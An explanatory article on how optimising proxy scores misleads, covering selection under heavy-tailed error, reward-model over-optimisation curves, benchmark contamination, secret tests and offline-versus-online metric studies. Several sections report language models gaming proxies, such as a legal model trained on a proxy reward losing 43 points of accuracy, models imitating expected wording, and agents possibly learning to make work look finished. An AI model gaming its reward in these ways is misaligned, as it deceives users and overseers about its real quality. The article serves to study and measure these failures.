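Developers usually compare many versions of a tool and keep the top scorer, or use a training algorithm that makes thousands of small changes to raise the score. Both are forms of optimisation, and how much damage they do depends mainly on what kind of error the score contains.

### Choosing the best of many tools

Suppose a tool's score *M* is the sum of its true value to users, *G*, and an error, *E*. *G* and *E* are independent, both average zero, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected true value of a tool with score *M* is then:

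- Expected *G* = *M* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*E*))

Here "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between tools. If *G* and *E* both have a variance of 1, a high score is on average half merit and half error.

A developer who tests 100 such tools and keeps the top scorer can expect it to score about 3.55, because the scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected true value is only half that, about 1.77. Selection still helps, because a tool picked at random has an expected true value of zero.

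The same arithmetic applies to versions of a privacy assistant. Suppose that the average version gives the user's considered preference on 80% of requests, and that true quality and error both have a standard deviation of three percentage points. The middle columns of the table show the results as the developer tests more versions. The last column shows a different kind of error, explained below.

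| Versions tested | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true quality, normal error | Winner's true quality if one version in 100 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| 100 | 90.6% | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| 1,000 | 93.8% | 86.9% | 80.0% |

With normally distributed error, the gap between score and quality keeps growing, but so does quality. The correlation between the two still falls, as Goodhart's law predicts, from 0.71 across all versions to about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers, whose scores are too similar to be much help in telling which is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign, since the developer still gains from every extra candidate.

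The formula above also covers normally distributed errors that are correlated with true value. The correlation changes the fraction, but the fraction is still the same at every score. Under these conditions, a score that is useful for mild selection remains useful however hard developers select.

### When more selection makes things worse

The last column of the table assumes that the score is exact for 99 versions in 100, and that the remaining one exploits a flaw in the test, perhaps because some test answers leaked into its training data. Versions that exploit the flaw are of average quality but outscore all the others. If the developer tests ten versions, there is a 90% chance that none exploits the flaw, in which case the winner is the best of the ten. If the developer tests 1,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the winner is no better than a version picked at random. The best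 number to test in this example is between 20 and 25.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how several such distributions affect a goal that ranges from 0 to 1. With exponentially distributed errors, stronger selection improves the goal at first and then makes no difference. With errors that follow a power law, which makes extremes even more common, the goal improves and then falls back to its level without selection.

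The fall happens because, among tools that clear a very high cut-off, the worse ones needed a larger error to clear it. When errors follow a power law, tools that needed a larger error also tend to exceed the cut-off by more, so the worst tools in the group tend to have the highest scores.

For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective developers can safely be. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, developers should keep at least about the top half of candidates. At 0.99, they can keep only the top 14%, and to keep only the top 1% safely they need a correlation of 0.99995. This is far stricter than in the normal case, where a correlation of 0.71 was enough to gain from picking the best of 1,000.

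The limit does not always hold, though. In one calculation, true value also followed a power law, so some candidates really were exceptional. Selection then became harmful only at about the top one in four million, whereas the rough limit for the same score would have been about one in 256.

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes of ever stronger selection:

| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens to the true value | A case where it arises |
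|---|---|---|
| None | It reaches its maximum, and the score stays informative. | True value is heavy-tailed and error is not. |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, though its correlation with the score fades. | Both are normal. |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum. | Error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, which is not heavy-tailed. |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum. | Error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger for worse tools. |

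Which case applies to a real score is an empirical question. Luck in the choice of test examples produces approximately normally distributed errors in accuracy, so luck alone should be benign. Leaked answers and exploitable shortcuts can occasionally produce huge errors, as in the last column of the first table.

Selecting for a score can also fail users when the test doesn't fully account for how the system affects them. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system, the score underestimated how far recommendations would change the user's tastes. Although score and goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system, the version with the highest score, 61,099, achieved only 986 on the goal. The best version for the user achieved 56,539.

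### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, is the best-known measurement of this kind of rise and fall. Companies often train language models to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Measuring how far such training departs from people's real preferences would take many human judgments, so the researchers used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of answers, optimised answers for a proxy's score, and then checked how the gold model scored those answers.

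One method of optimisation was best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *K*, which describes how far the chosen answers differ statistically from the model's usual ones. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain in gold score closely followed this formula:

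- Gain = *α*√*K* − *βK*

The coefficients *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. With made-up values of 1 and 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gives a gain of about 0.75, the best of 150 gives the maximum of 1, and the best of 22,000 gives 0.75 again. The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The gain also rose and then fell with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, but it followed a different formula.

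If the proxies' only fault had been independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. It fell instead, which the researchers attributed mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation pushes answers into a range where the proxy no longer tracks the gold score. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, and its gold model was only a stand-in for human judgement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later studied how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derived a limit roughly proportional to √min(ln *N*, *K*), where *N* is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Optimising beyond about *K* = ln *N* brings no further benefit and risks harm.

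Results from experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted effect of the amount of data. The formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons, which is similar to the example of the 100 tools. They too used a large reward model in place of people.

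Retraining the proxy also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used simulations with a gold model, found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold model.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimising a proxy can make real performance rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, for example, it still ranks them correctly, and optimising it does no harm. The effect depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kind of answer that optimisation pushes towards.

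*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward and then tested it on 320 held-out examples. Its accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before the training. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four earlier errors. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. At three early checkpoints, accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 44% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. Dataset accuracy revealed the problem in this case because the model had been trained on a different measure.

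Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the shape of the curve before optimization starts, using a sample of items that several people have rated. Their formula has the same form as the one for best-of-*n*. One coefficient measures how well the proxy and the ratings agree on average, and the other measures how the gain bends as the items the proxy scores highest come to dominate. Two proxies with the same correlation with the ratings can therefore give different results.

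The predictions were more accurate than those based on average agreement alone, and here the ratings came from people. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to *K* = 0.1, which is less optimisation than picking the better of two answers (*K* = 0.19). In a small experiment with real training, the gain was about half what idealised optimisation would give. Developers can use the method to help decide whether to start optimising, but not yet to decide when to stop.

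Selection and training can favour different proxies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-*n* selection, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. A reward model's accuracy on stored comparisons therefore doesn't fully predict how good the resulting tool will be.

### Luck on a reused test

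Part of the error in a score comes from luck with the particular examples in the test, and part comes from the difference between what the test measures and what users want. The two parts need different remedies. If the error among the 100 assistants were entirely luck, the winner would average about 85.3%, its true quality, on fresh tests from the same source. If the error came instead from hurried taps that the winner had learned to imitate, it would score 90.6% again on a fresh set of hurried taps.

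Statisticians can put a limit on the luck. Suppose a developer fixes *k* models in advance and tests them all on the same *n* examples. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, every model's test accuracy is within the following distance of its accuracy on unlimited data from the same source:

- Largest likely error = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one model, the chance of an error larger than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). For *k* models, the chance that at least one has such an error is at most *k* times that. Setting this bound equal to *δ* and solving for *t* gives the formula. The table uses *δ* = 0.05, or 95% confidence.

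| Models compared | Limit with 1,000 examples | Limit with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |

When developers compare a million models instead of one, the limit only slightly more than doubles, so a large enough test should be trustworthy even if it is heavily used.

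The guarantee fails if developers use the scores to decide what to try next. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) compares this to an analyst who uses the data to choose which variables to study and then runs a standard significance test on the same data. The test does not account for those earlier choices.

In an extreme case, someone writes 1,000 programs that answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Each scores about 50%, give or take half a point. The person then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and combines all the programs by majority vote. The combined program scores about 60% on this test but 50% on any other, because the reversals fit the programs only to this test's answers. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), a simple strategy of this kind can bias a score by as much as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number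 of models tested and *n* is the number of test questions. This bias grows much faster with *k* than the limit for models fixed in advance.

In practice, overfitting from repeated use of a test set has been much smaller than theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 machine-learning competitions on the platform Kaggle. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly against one test set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers one reason, which is that real models resemble one another, so testing 100 of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing 100 unrelated ones.

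### ImageNet, and why flawed benchmarks can still work

By 2019, researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. That year, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

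The pattern of these losses doesn't fit a decade of overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and to about 1.7 points in the same comparison on a second benchmark, CIFAR-10. The rankings also hardly changed. The model that placed fourth on the old test came first on the new one, but it was practically level with the previous leader.

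Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost as high as they had on the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a statistical bias in how the new test had been matched to the old one for image quality. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

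The old benchmark was therefore a reliable guide to which classifier was best, but not to how often a classifier would be right on new photographs. This helps make sense of the views of Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a new book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He has studied both where they went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway.

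The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, on its page about the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a benchmark as a competition to rank models on test data. A ranking can still be correct when faults in the benchmark make the scores inaccurate. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that, when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for a benchmark is to collect only one label for each example.

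Errors that a model can learn can still distort rankings, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. The ImageNet result shows that a test can remain a valid measure of image classification after years of competition on it. It can't show that higher-scoring classifiers are more useful to anyone, because Recht and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on two sets of labelled photographs.

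### Benchmarks that many developers target

ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images, but language models learn from large parts of the public internet, where test questions and answers may also appear. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, which makes its score a poor predictor of its accuracy on new questions.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from which METR took its tasks. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, summarise OpenAI's reasons. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the benchmark's reference solutions from memory. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct code. The proportion in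 the whole benchmark is probably lower, since a strong model is most likely to fail the faulty problems.

Leaked solutions raise scores, while tests that reject correct code lower them. Once models have solved most of the sound problems, a developer can gain further points mainly by matching the quirks of the faulty tests, which is easiest for a model that has seen the answers.

Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro includes code that was never public. Landgrebe and Smith, who are sceptical of AI in general, accept that part of the difference is because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and harder. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to contamination.

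Contamination is also hard to detect. Landgrebe and Smith cite work by Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the questions. But a review of 55 studies found no detection method that worked reliably for all kinds of contamination and all kinds of access to a model. Buyers can seldom rule out contamination, but they should not assume that every high score depends on it.

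Selective reporting can inflate a score even when no test questions have leaked. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, and each version would get 70% on unlimited questions. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 72.2% on average, so publishing only that score makes the model look about two points better than it is. The effect is usually smaller because versions of one model tend to make many of the same errors. Companies have also reported selectively on leaderboards based on user votes.

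Developers can also train for the test task, which means training the model on the kind of problem a benchmark contains without showing it the benchmark's questions. The model actually gets better at that kind of problem, so a fresh set of similar questions would confirm the improvement. The drawback is that the developer neglects other improvements to do this.

Suppose users care equally about eight skills and a benchmark tests four of them. A developer has eight units of effort, and the quality of each skill is the square root of the effort spent on it. Spreading the effort evenly gives each skill a quality of 1, for a benchmark total of 4 and a total value to users of 8. Spending all the effort on the four tested skills raises the benchmark total to about 5.7 but lowers the total value to users to 5.7 too. The score has risen by 41% and the tool's value has fallen by 29%, even though nobody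 has cheated and every point on the benchmark reflects a real skill.

A similar problem can occur on a smaller scale when developers optimise a measure of quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment in which a change to a model's instructions raised a score for its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the model imitated the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

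### Private and refreshed tests

An obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse whether this would also discourage narrow training. In their model, a developer and an evaluator each know only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will test, and the developer then trains a model to score as high as possible.

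They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out tasks that matter, because the developer has no reason to work on the omitted ones. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random and in secret, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might come up. In the example with eight skills, a developer who thinks all eight are equally likely to appear would go back to spreading its effort evenly.

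Truong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects. They identified eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI systems and assumed the evaluator knew only tasks that relied on four of them. Secret random testing brought society close to the best possible outcome if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on. Publishing the evaluator's tasks led to a worse outcome, no matter how many were published.

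This holds only if the developer doesn't know how limited the evaluator is. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator can test only four skills has the same reason to specialise as before. Repeated testing makes that guess easier, because every round reveals some tasks.

Revealing fewer tasks each round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. Suppose there are 400 tasks, and a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over 25 tasks is typically off by about four points, while a score on a single task is off by 20. After ten rounds, the developer has seen up to 250 tasks if each round reveals 25, but only ten if each reveals one. In the paper's simplest version, the limit on society's loss would then be about 38% of its highest possible level with 25 tasks per round and 2% with one. An evaluator who wants scores steady enough for a weekly leaderboard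 therefore has to accept substantial leakage.

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding and filling gaps in its own test. When the evaluator did this in their simulation, the loss from leakage rose at first and then shrank, and an evaluator that corrected its test faster could reveal more tasks. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default. Real evaluators may struggle to update fast enough. HELM, a well-known collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

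Replacing the questions is easier. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks monthly from recent sources. *Position* (2025) argues for competitions as a standard way to test generative AI, on the grounds that a good test should contain no example too similar to one in the training data. A test that a model can't have seen deals with contamination, and also with lucky scores if developers can't choose which result to publish. But developers can still train for the kind of task in the test.

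For some dynamic benchmarks, developers collect examples that current models get wrong, train new models on them, and repeat. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Keeping a test private makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found faults that a buyer could not have found if the test had been secret.

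A privacy assistant's developers could get much of the benefit cheaply by collecting decisions from new users and testing only the final version, once, on those decisions. That would remove the part of the score that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from imitating hurried taps. To detect that second part, evaluators need information from outside the test. Truong and colleagues suggest sources including user reports of failures that the existing benchmarks did not predict.

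## How well dataset scores predict users' response

Online companies can check how well a dataset score predicts customers' behaviour by scoring a new model offline, then showing it to some customers in a randomised experiment. Published results vary widely. At one company, better scores had almost no relation to customers' behaviour, while at another the score identified the better of two models up to 97% of the time.

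### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes what the travel site Booking.com learned from deploying about 150 models. One chart covers 23 comparisons between a model that had already proved its value in a randomised experiment and a newer model meant to replace it. It plots the newer model's gain in offline score against the change in a business measure, such as the conversion rate (the share of visitors who book).

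The offline score was AUC for models that classify and mean reciprocal rank for models that order a list. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the right item, so a list scores 1/3 if the customer chose the third hotel.

According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, most of the newer models scored better offline, but the correlation between offline gains and business gains was −0.1. With 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a weak positive relation is possible, but a strong one is unlikely among models like these.

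Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations. One is that value becomes saturated. After years of work, a model may already deliver nearly all the business value it can, so better predictions change nothing that customers care about.

Another reason is that an update affects few users. Motohashi's slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), give the example of an old model that is right 80% of the time. The new model corrects half of the old errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases, which raises accuracy to 85%. The two models then disagree in only 15% of cases, and everyone else sees the same page as before. The company therefore needs nearly seven visitors for each one who could react to the change, so noise may hide a real benefit.

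Developers may also have over-optimised a proxy, such as clicks. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was looking at. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many near-identical options reduced conversion. Fourth, very accurate predictions can unsettle people. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a system that recommended destinations.

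Only the hotel example clearly involves Goodhart's law. The offline score may still correctly show which model predicts better, even if better predictions no longer add value or an update affects too few users for the difference to be detected.

Offline scores also don't measure speed. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service in an experiment, a 30% increase in delay reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A larger model that predicts slightly better but responds more slowly could therefore lose bookings.

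### Why a low correlation can mislead

Every older model on the chart was already a success, and its replacement probably differed from it only a little. Such a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is strong. Suppose that across all possible models, good and bad, offline score and business value have a correlation of *r*. If the models in a comparison have only a fraction *u* of the full spread in scores, and nothing else changes, their correlation is:

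- Correlation in the narrow range = *ru* / √(*r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*²)

If *r* is 0.8 and the models cover a fifth of the full spread, this gives 0.26, which is at the upper edge of the interval for Booking.com's data. The chart also pools models that do different jobs, and an extra point of AUC may not add the same number of bookings for each. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether offline scores can distinguish good models from bad ones.

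Bernardi and colleagues also report that every family of models helped the business, and that machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects. Some of the largest improvements came from changing the problem instead of raising the score on the old one. For example, a team could infer travellers' preferences from their reviews instead of their clicks.

The offline scores may have lost their meaning as teams optimised them, but ordinary diminishing returns would look the same. Telling the two apart would require calculating a similar correlation for early versions of the models.

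### A recommender for research papers

Docear is a free program that lets researchers organise their reading as mind maps and recommends papers from a collection of 1.8 million. Beel and Langer (2015), in *A Comparison of Offline Evaluations, Online Evaluations, and User Studies*, compared three ways of choosing which papers to recommend. One matched the words in a user's mind maps, one matched the papers cited in those maps, and one gave everybody the same list of works on academic writing.

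For the offline test, the researchers removed the paper a user had added most recently and checked whether it appeared among the top ten recommendations. They also recorded how 4,700 users responded to 430,893 real recommendations. The last row of the table shows how often users added a recommended paper's bibliographic details to a mind map, a strong sign that they planned to cite the paper.

| | Words | Citations | Same list for all |
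|---|---|---|---|
| Removed paper in top ten (offline) | 6.21% | 0.41% | 0.03% |
| Recommendations clicked | 6.53% | 5.25% | 4.11% |
| Average rating out of 5 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 2.10 |
| Bibliographic details added | 0.53% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

The word method beat the citation method by a factor of 15 on the offline test and by a factor of more than five on two other offline measures. With real users, the word method got only about a quarter more clicks and slightly better ratings, and the two methods were nearly equal on planned citations. A developer who had relied on the offline test would probably have dropped the citation method without trying it on users.

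Click rates also varied somewhat over time. Beel, Langer and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations*, had earlier studied 57,050 recommendations from the same program. At that time, users clicked more often on recommendations based on citations (8.27%) than on those based on words (6.34%), although the word-based recommendations scored far higher offline.

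The design of the offline test explains much of the discrepancy. The test accepts only one paper as correct, so an excellent recommendation that the user had never come across counts as a mistake. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (Beel, 2015) calls this a fundamental problem, because people use a recommender when they don't know all the relevant papers. Authors also cite papers for reasons other than relevance, such as wanting to seem up to date.

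The offline test was still right about the common reading list. Users clicked on it fairly often but almost never planned to cite anything from it, so here clicks were more misleading than the offline test.

In the 2013 study, the offline test predicted better results for anonymous users than for registered ones (6.98% against 4.36%), but anonymous users clicked less (4.73% against 7.35%). Beel and colleagues suspect that anonymous users are more concerned about privacy and dislike having their mind maps analysed. A privacy assistant that learns from its users' past decisions could meet the same reluctance, which would not show up in the stored decisions.

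Beel concludes that offline tests are probably unsuitable for research-paper recommenders. The correlations in the 2015 study are more favorable to offline tests than this conclusion suggests. Across the settings that Beel and Langer tried, every offline measure had a correlation of at least 0.52 with users' ratings. The highest was 0.67, though the same measure had a correlation of only 0.28 with clicks.

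Beel also considers whether the dataset might measure the quality of recommendations better than users' clicks do. Researchers ideally inspect a paper carefully before citing it, while a click takes a second, so citations could reflect a more considered preference. Beel answers that recommendations users reject can never be useful, however relevant they are. This is convincing for a method that users ignore, but Beel accepts that an offline test could help to choose between two methods with similar click rates.

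### Twelve recommenders at a travel agency

Peska and Vojtas (2018), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, compared offline scores with customers' behaviour at a medium-sized Czech travel agency. They scored 800 versions of a recommender on past visits to the agency's website, using 18 measures of accuracy, novelty and variety. The measures often conflicted, and for about two-thirds of the versions, no other version was better all round.

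They then tested 12 versions on the live site for a month, chosen to include some of the best and worst on each measure. Among customers who had viewed up to five tours, the most successful version got clicks on 1.12% of its recommendations and the least successful on 0.56%. Yet both had the same AUC (0.80) and nearly the same scores on the other ranking measures.

One difference between them was that the least successful version avoided tours the customer had already viewed. Peska and Vojtas suspect that people like to be reminded of tours they are considering, or trust a recommender more when it shows them something familiar. The 12 versions received only 928 clicks in total over the month, so small differences between them could easily be chance, but a twofold difference is less likely to be.

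How well the offline scores predicted clicks also depended on the customer. For people who had viewed one or two tours, versions with better ranking scores tended to get more clicks. The relation weakened for customers with longer histories and became negative for those who had viewed 16 or more. Perhaps these customers had already seen the obvious choices and wanted something new. Newcomers would have dominated an average over all customers, which would have hidden the reversal.

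Peska and Vojtas also trained a program to predict click rates from the offline scores, and used it to pick new versions from the original 800. In a second live test, the versions picked for their predicted click rates had a click rate of 0.69%, against 0.64% for the winner of the first test. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had used offline scores to find versions about as good as the previous winner without testing all 800 live.

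Other comparisons have been more favourable to dataset scores. Peska and Vojtas note that in a 2017 job recommendation contest, most of the teams invited to a live round did about as well there as they had offline.

### Where offline scores and sales agreed

*Applying Deep Learning to Airbnb Search* (Haldar et al., 2019) describes how the home-rental company introduced neural networks to rank its search results. Its main offline score was NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives a relevant item more credit the nearer it is to the top. An item gets full credit in first place, half in third place and one-third in seventh place. NDCG adds up this credit and divides the total by the best score possible for that search.

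Over successive models, Airbnb's NDCG and its bookings rose together. But the first neural network made no difference to bookings, and the team's failed attempts outnumbered its successes. Eppo's *Machine learning teams are AB experimentation teams* reports that Airbnb's ranking team compared 20 versions and found only a loose correlation between offline scores and live results. Most versions did very well offline but had no effect in use. Eppo sells software for live experiments, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

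The two accounts are compatible. Suppose a team builds 20 models that all improve the offline score, and five of them also increase bookings. If the team keeps only those five, a chart of its progress will show score and bookings rising together at every step. Yet each model that improved the offline score had only a one-in-four chance of increasing bookings.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* by counting how often the model with the better offline score also won in live experiments. They compared 114 pairs of ranking models for Amazon's product search. In the live experiments, they showed customers lists that merged both models' results and measured which model led to more purchases. They also scored the models offline on about two million past searches.

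With past purchases as labels, NDCG for the top ten products agreed with customers on 107 of the 114 pairs (94%). The difference in purchases was statistically significant in 101 pairs, and NDCG agreed with customers on 98 of these (97%).

The choice of label made a large difference. Wang and colleagues also labelled each product with its estimated probability of purchase, based on how often people bought it when it appeared for the same search. Offline scores using this label agreed with customers on only 62% to 75% of the 114 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. NDCG with this label was slightly better at detecting statistically significant differences between models offline, so a clear offline result did not guarantee that customers would agree.

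The Amazon result is strong evidence that a good offline score can predict what customers will buy, but it tells us less about whether they were glad they bought it. The offline and online results agree partly because both count purchases. Most of the pairs also differed clearly in the live experiments, whereas Booking.com was comparing successful models with their likely replacements.

### Language models and construct validity

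A click-prediction score has an obvious counterpart in users' behaviour, which is whether they click. Benchmarks for language models, however, are often said to measure something broader, such as reasoning or safety, so they need construct validity, meaning that they must actually measure it.

Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford experiment on medical advice, also led *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They found common weaknesses in how benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. These weaknesses undermine the conclusions people draw from the benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

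Suppose a benchmark of "reasoning" consists of school arithmetic problems. A developer who wants a model to help people compare insurance policies can't tell whether a ten-point gain reflects better logic, fewer multiplication errors or greater familiarity with the format. Only better logic is likely to help much with comparing policies.

The review examined how benchmarks were designed but not how users responded to the models, so it gives reasons to expect a gap between scores and users' response without measuring one. METR's comparison is more direct evidence, because it found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests.

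### Tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks use work that people have paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

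This solves several problems with ordinary benchmarks. The projects are work that somebody wanted done, and the judges look at the finished product instead of matching it to a stored answer. One serious fault can also make an otherwise excellent project fail, as it might with a real client. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore better evidence of useful progress than the same rise on exam questions.

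But the judges did not commission the work. They can assess what a reasonable client would accept, but they may not know what the actual client cared about or be able to ask. They also cannot see what happened when the client used the result.

Even a real client's acceptance is an imperfect proxy for satisfaction and outcomes. Someone who orders a logo can see whether they like it, so acceptance is close to satisfaction and perhaps to the outcome. But a client may accept a financial spreadsheet because it looks professional, and discover a wrong formula only after making a decision based on it. If developers train agents to get their work accepted, the agents may get better at making work look finished, which would do the most harm where faults are hard to see.

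Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't measure how useful the failures are. Suppose an agent produces ten architectural drawings that would each take a professional ten hours. Four are acceptable, and the other six each need an hour's correction. The agent scores 40%, but a professional who uses it spends six hours on corrections, plus the time needed to check all ten drawings, instead of 100 hours on drawing. If the six failures were useless, the score would still be 40%, but the professional would have 60 hours of drawing left to do. The index is therefore a good measure of how often an agent can replace a freelancer, but it is less reliable for predicting how much an agent would help one.

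### When an offline score predicts well

The label should be as close as possible to the response that matters. At Amazon, replacing actual purchases with estimated purchase probabilities turned a very good predictor into a mediocre one. For a privacy assistant, the labels should come from decisions people made with time and information, since labels from hurried taps will mostly predict what people tap when they are hurried.

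The difference in scores should also be large. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, argue that small offline differences do not translate into any change in online performance. Offline scores are better for discarding the weakest of 50 candidates than for choosing between the best two.

The test must resemble actual use, but Hidasi and Czapp show that it often doesn't. Many researchers split their data at random, which lets a model learn from events that happened after those it must predict. Others make a recommender rank the right item against only 100 random alternatives instead of the whole catalogue. An item that ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 in the full catalogue has a more than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 in such a sample, although no user would scroll far enough to see it in the full ranking.

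Choices about the data can even reverse a result. In one of Hidasi and Czapp's experiments, a neural network beat a simpler method by 5.7% when both learned from the full history, but did 29.6% worse when both learned from only the last 14 days. A company that retrains on recent data could pick the wrong method if it relies on a test that used years of data.

For dataset scores to predict users' response, accurate prediction must also be what makes the tool useful. Hidasi and Czapp point out that a recommender that predicted people's behaviour perfectly would suggest only what they were going to choose anyway. Accurate prediction is more useful in a privacy assistant, because it saves users the effort of making a decision even when they would have made the same one.

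Greater accuracy may also fail to improve results because other people react to the tool. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) analyses advertising platforms that predict clicks and purchases. Advertisers' automated bidding programs adjust to the new predictions, so a more accurate model does not necessarily raise the platform's revenue or the overall benefit. Similarly, if many people used an assistant that denied location requests from torch apps, the makers of those apps might start describing them as maps.

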